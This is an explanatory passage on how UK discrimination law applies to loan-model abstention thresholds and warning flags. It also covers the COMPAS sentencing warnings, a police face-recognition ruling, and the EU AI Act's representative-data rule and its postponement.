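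Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, at a particular disadvantage. An abstention threshold is a neutral rule. If a group gets more uncertain predictions, its members more often have to wait for a manual review and depend on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this is a disadvantage in itself. So treatment can be legally unfair in the sense of step 5 even if the model makes no more errors for that group than for others.

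Such a rule is still lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrongful refusals. The lender would have to show that abstention reduces them and that less discriminatory measures would not be enough. Alternatives include recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for groups and showing a warning. A warning is easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker still sees the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues think that neither abstention nor a warning is likely to be direct discrimination, because a prediction's uncertainty depends on many things besides a person's group.

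They assume that underrepresented groups get more uncertain predictions, which is not always true. For example, they expect predictions of reoffending to be more uncertain for women, but Kuzucu and colleagues found lower uncertainty for women in the COMPAS data. In that case the threshold would mainly affect men, who could bring the same kind of claim.

It is unclear whether warnings lead to better decisions. In the worst case for an applicant, the model correctly predicts repayment, but the loan officer treats the yellow flag as a reason to refuse. Sargeant and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that most decisions to override an algorithm were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. A few decision-makers outperformed the algorithm, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

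In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but required five written warnings with every report. The warnings are a kind of friction, but critics doubt that they make much difference, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and may anchor on the score once they have seen it.

Warnings can also weaken other protections. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK law has allowed most fully automated decisions, but people can demand human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A lender could therefore leave applicants with fewer rights by adding an employee who sees the yellow flags but almost always agrees with the model.

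UK public bodies also have a duty to look for discrimination before it happens. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the ruling did not require proof that the software was biased.

### The EU's rule on representative data

The EU's AI Act regulates the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must reflect the place and setting of that use. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination,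 especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs, as in lending.

Article 10 does not set a minimum number of examples or a required share for any group. By Liu and colleagues' formula, small or difficult groups should often make up a larger share of the dataset than of the population, and Article 10's words "sufficiently" and "suitable" allow this. The requirement to avoid errors also matters, since a dataset that matches the population can still contain label bias.

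The rule does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, it was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used in areas such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rule to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates will have to comply only if their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

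The same regulation makes it easier to obtain the group labels that methods such as group DRO need. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amended version extends this permission to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but only where the processing is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. The amended version already applies, so developers can start checking for bias before Article 10 takes effect.
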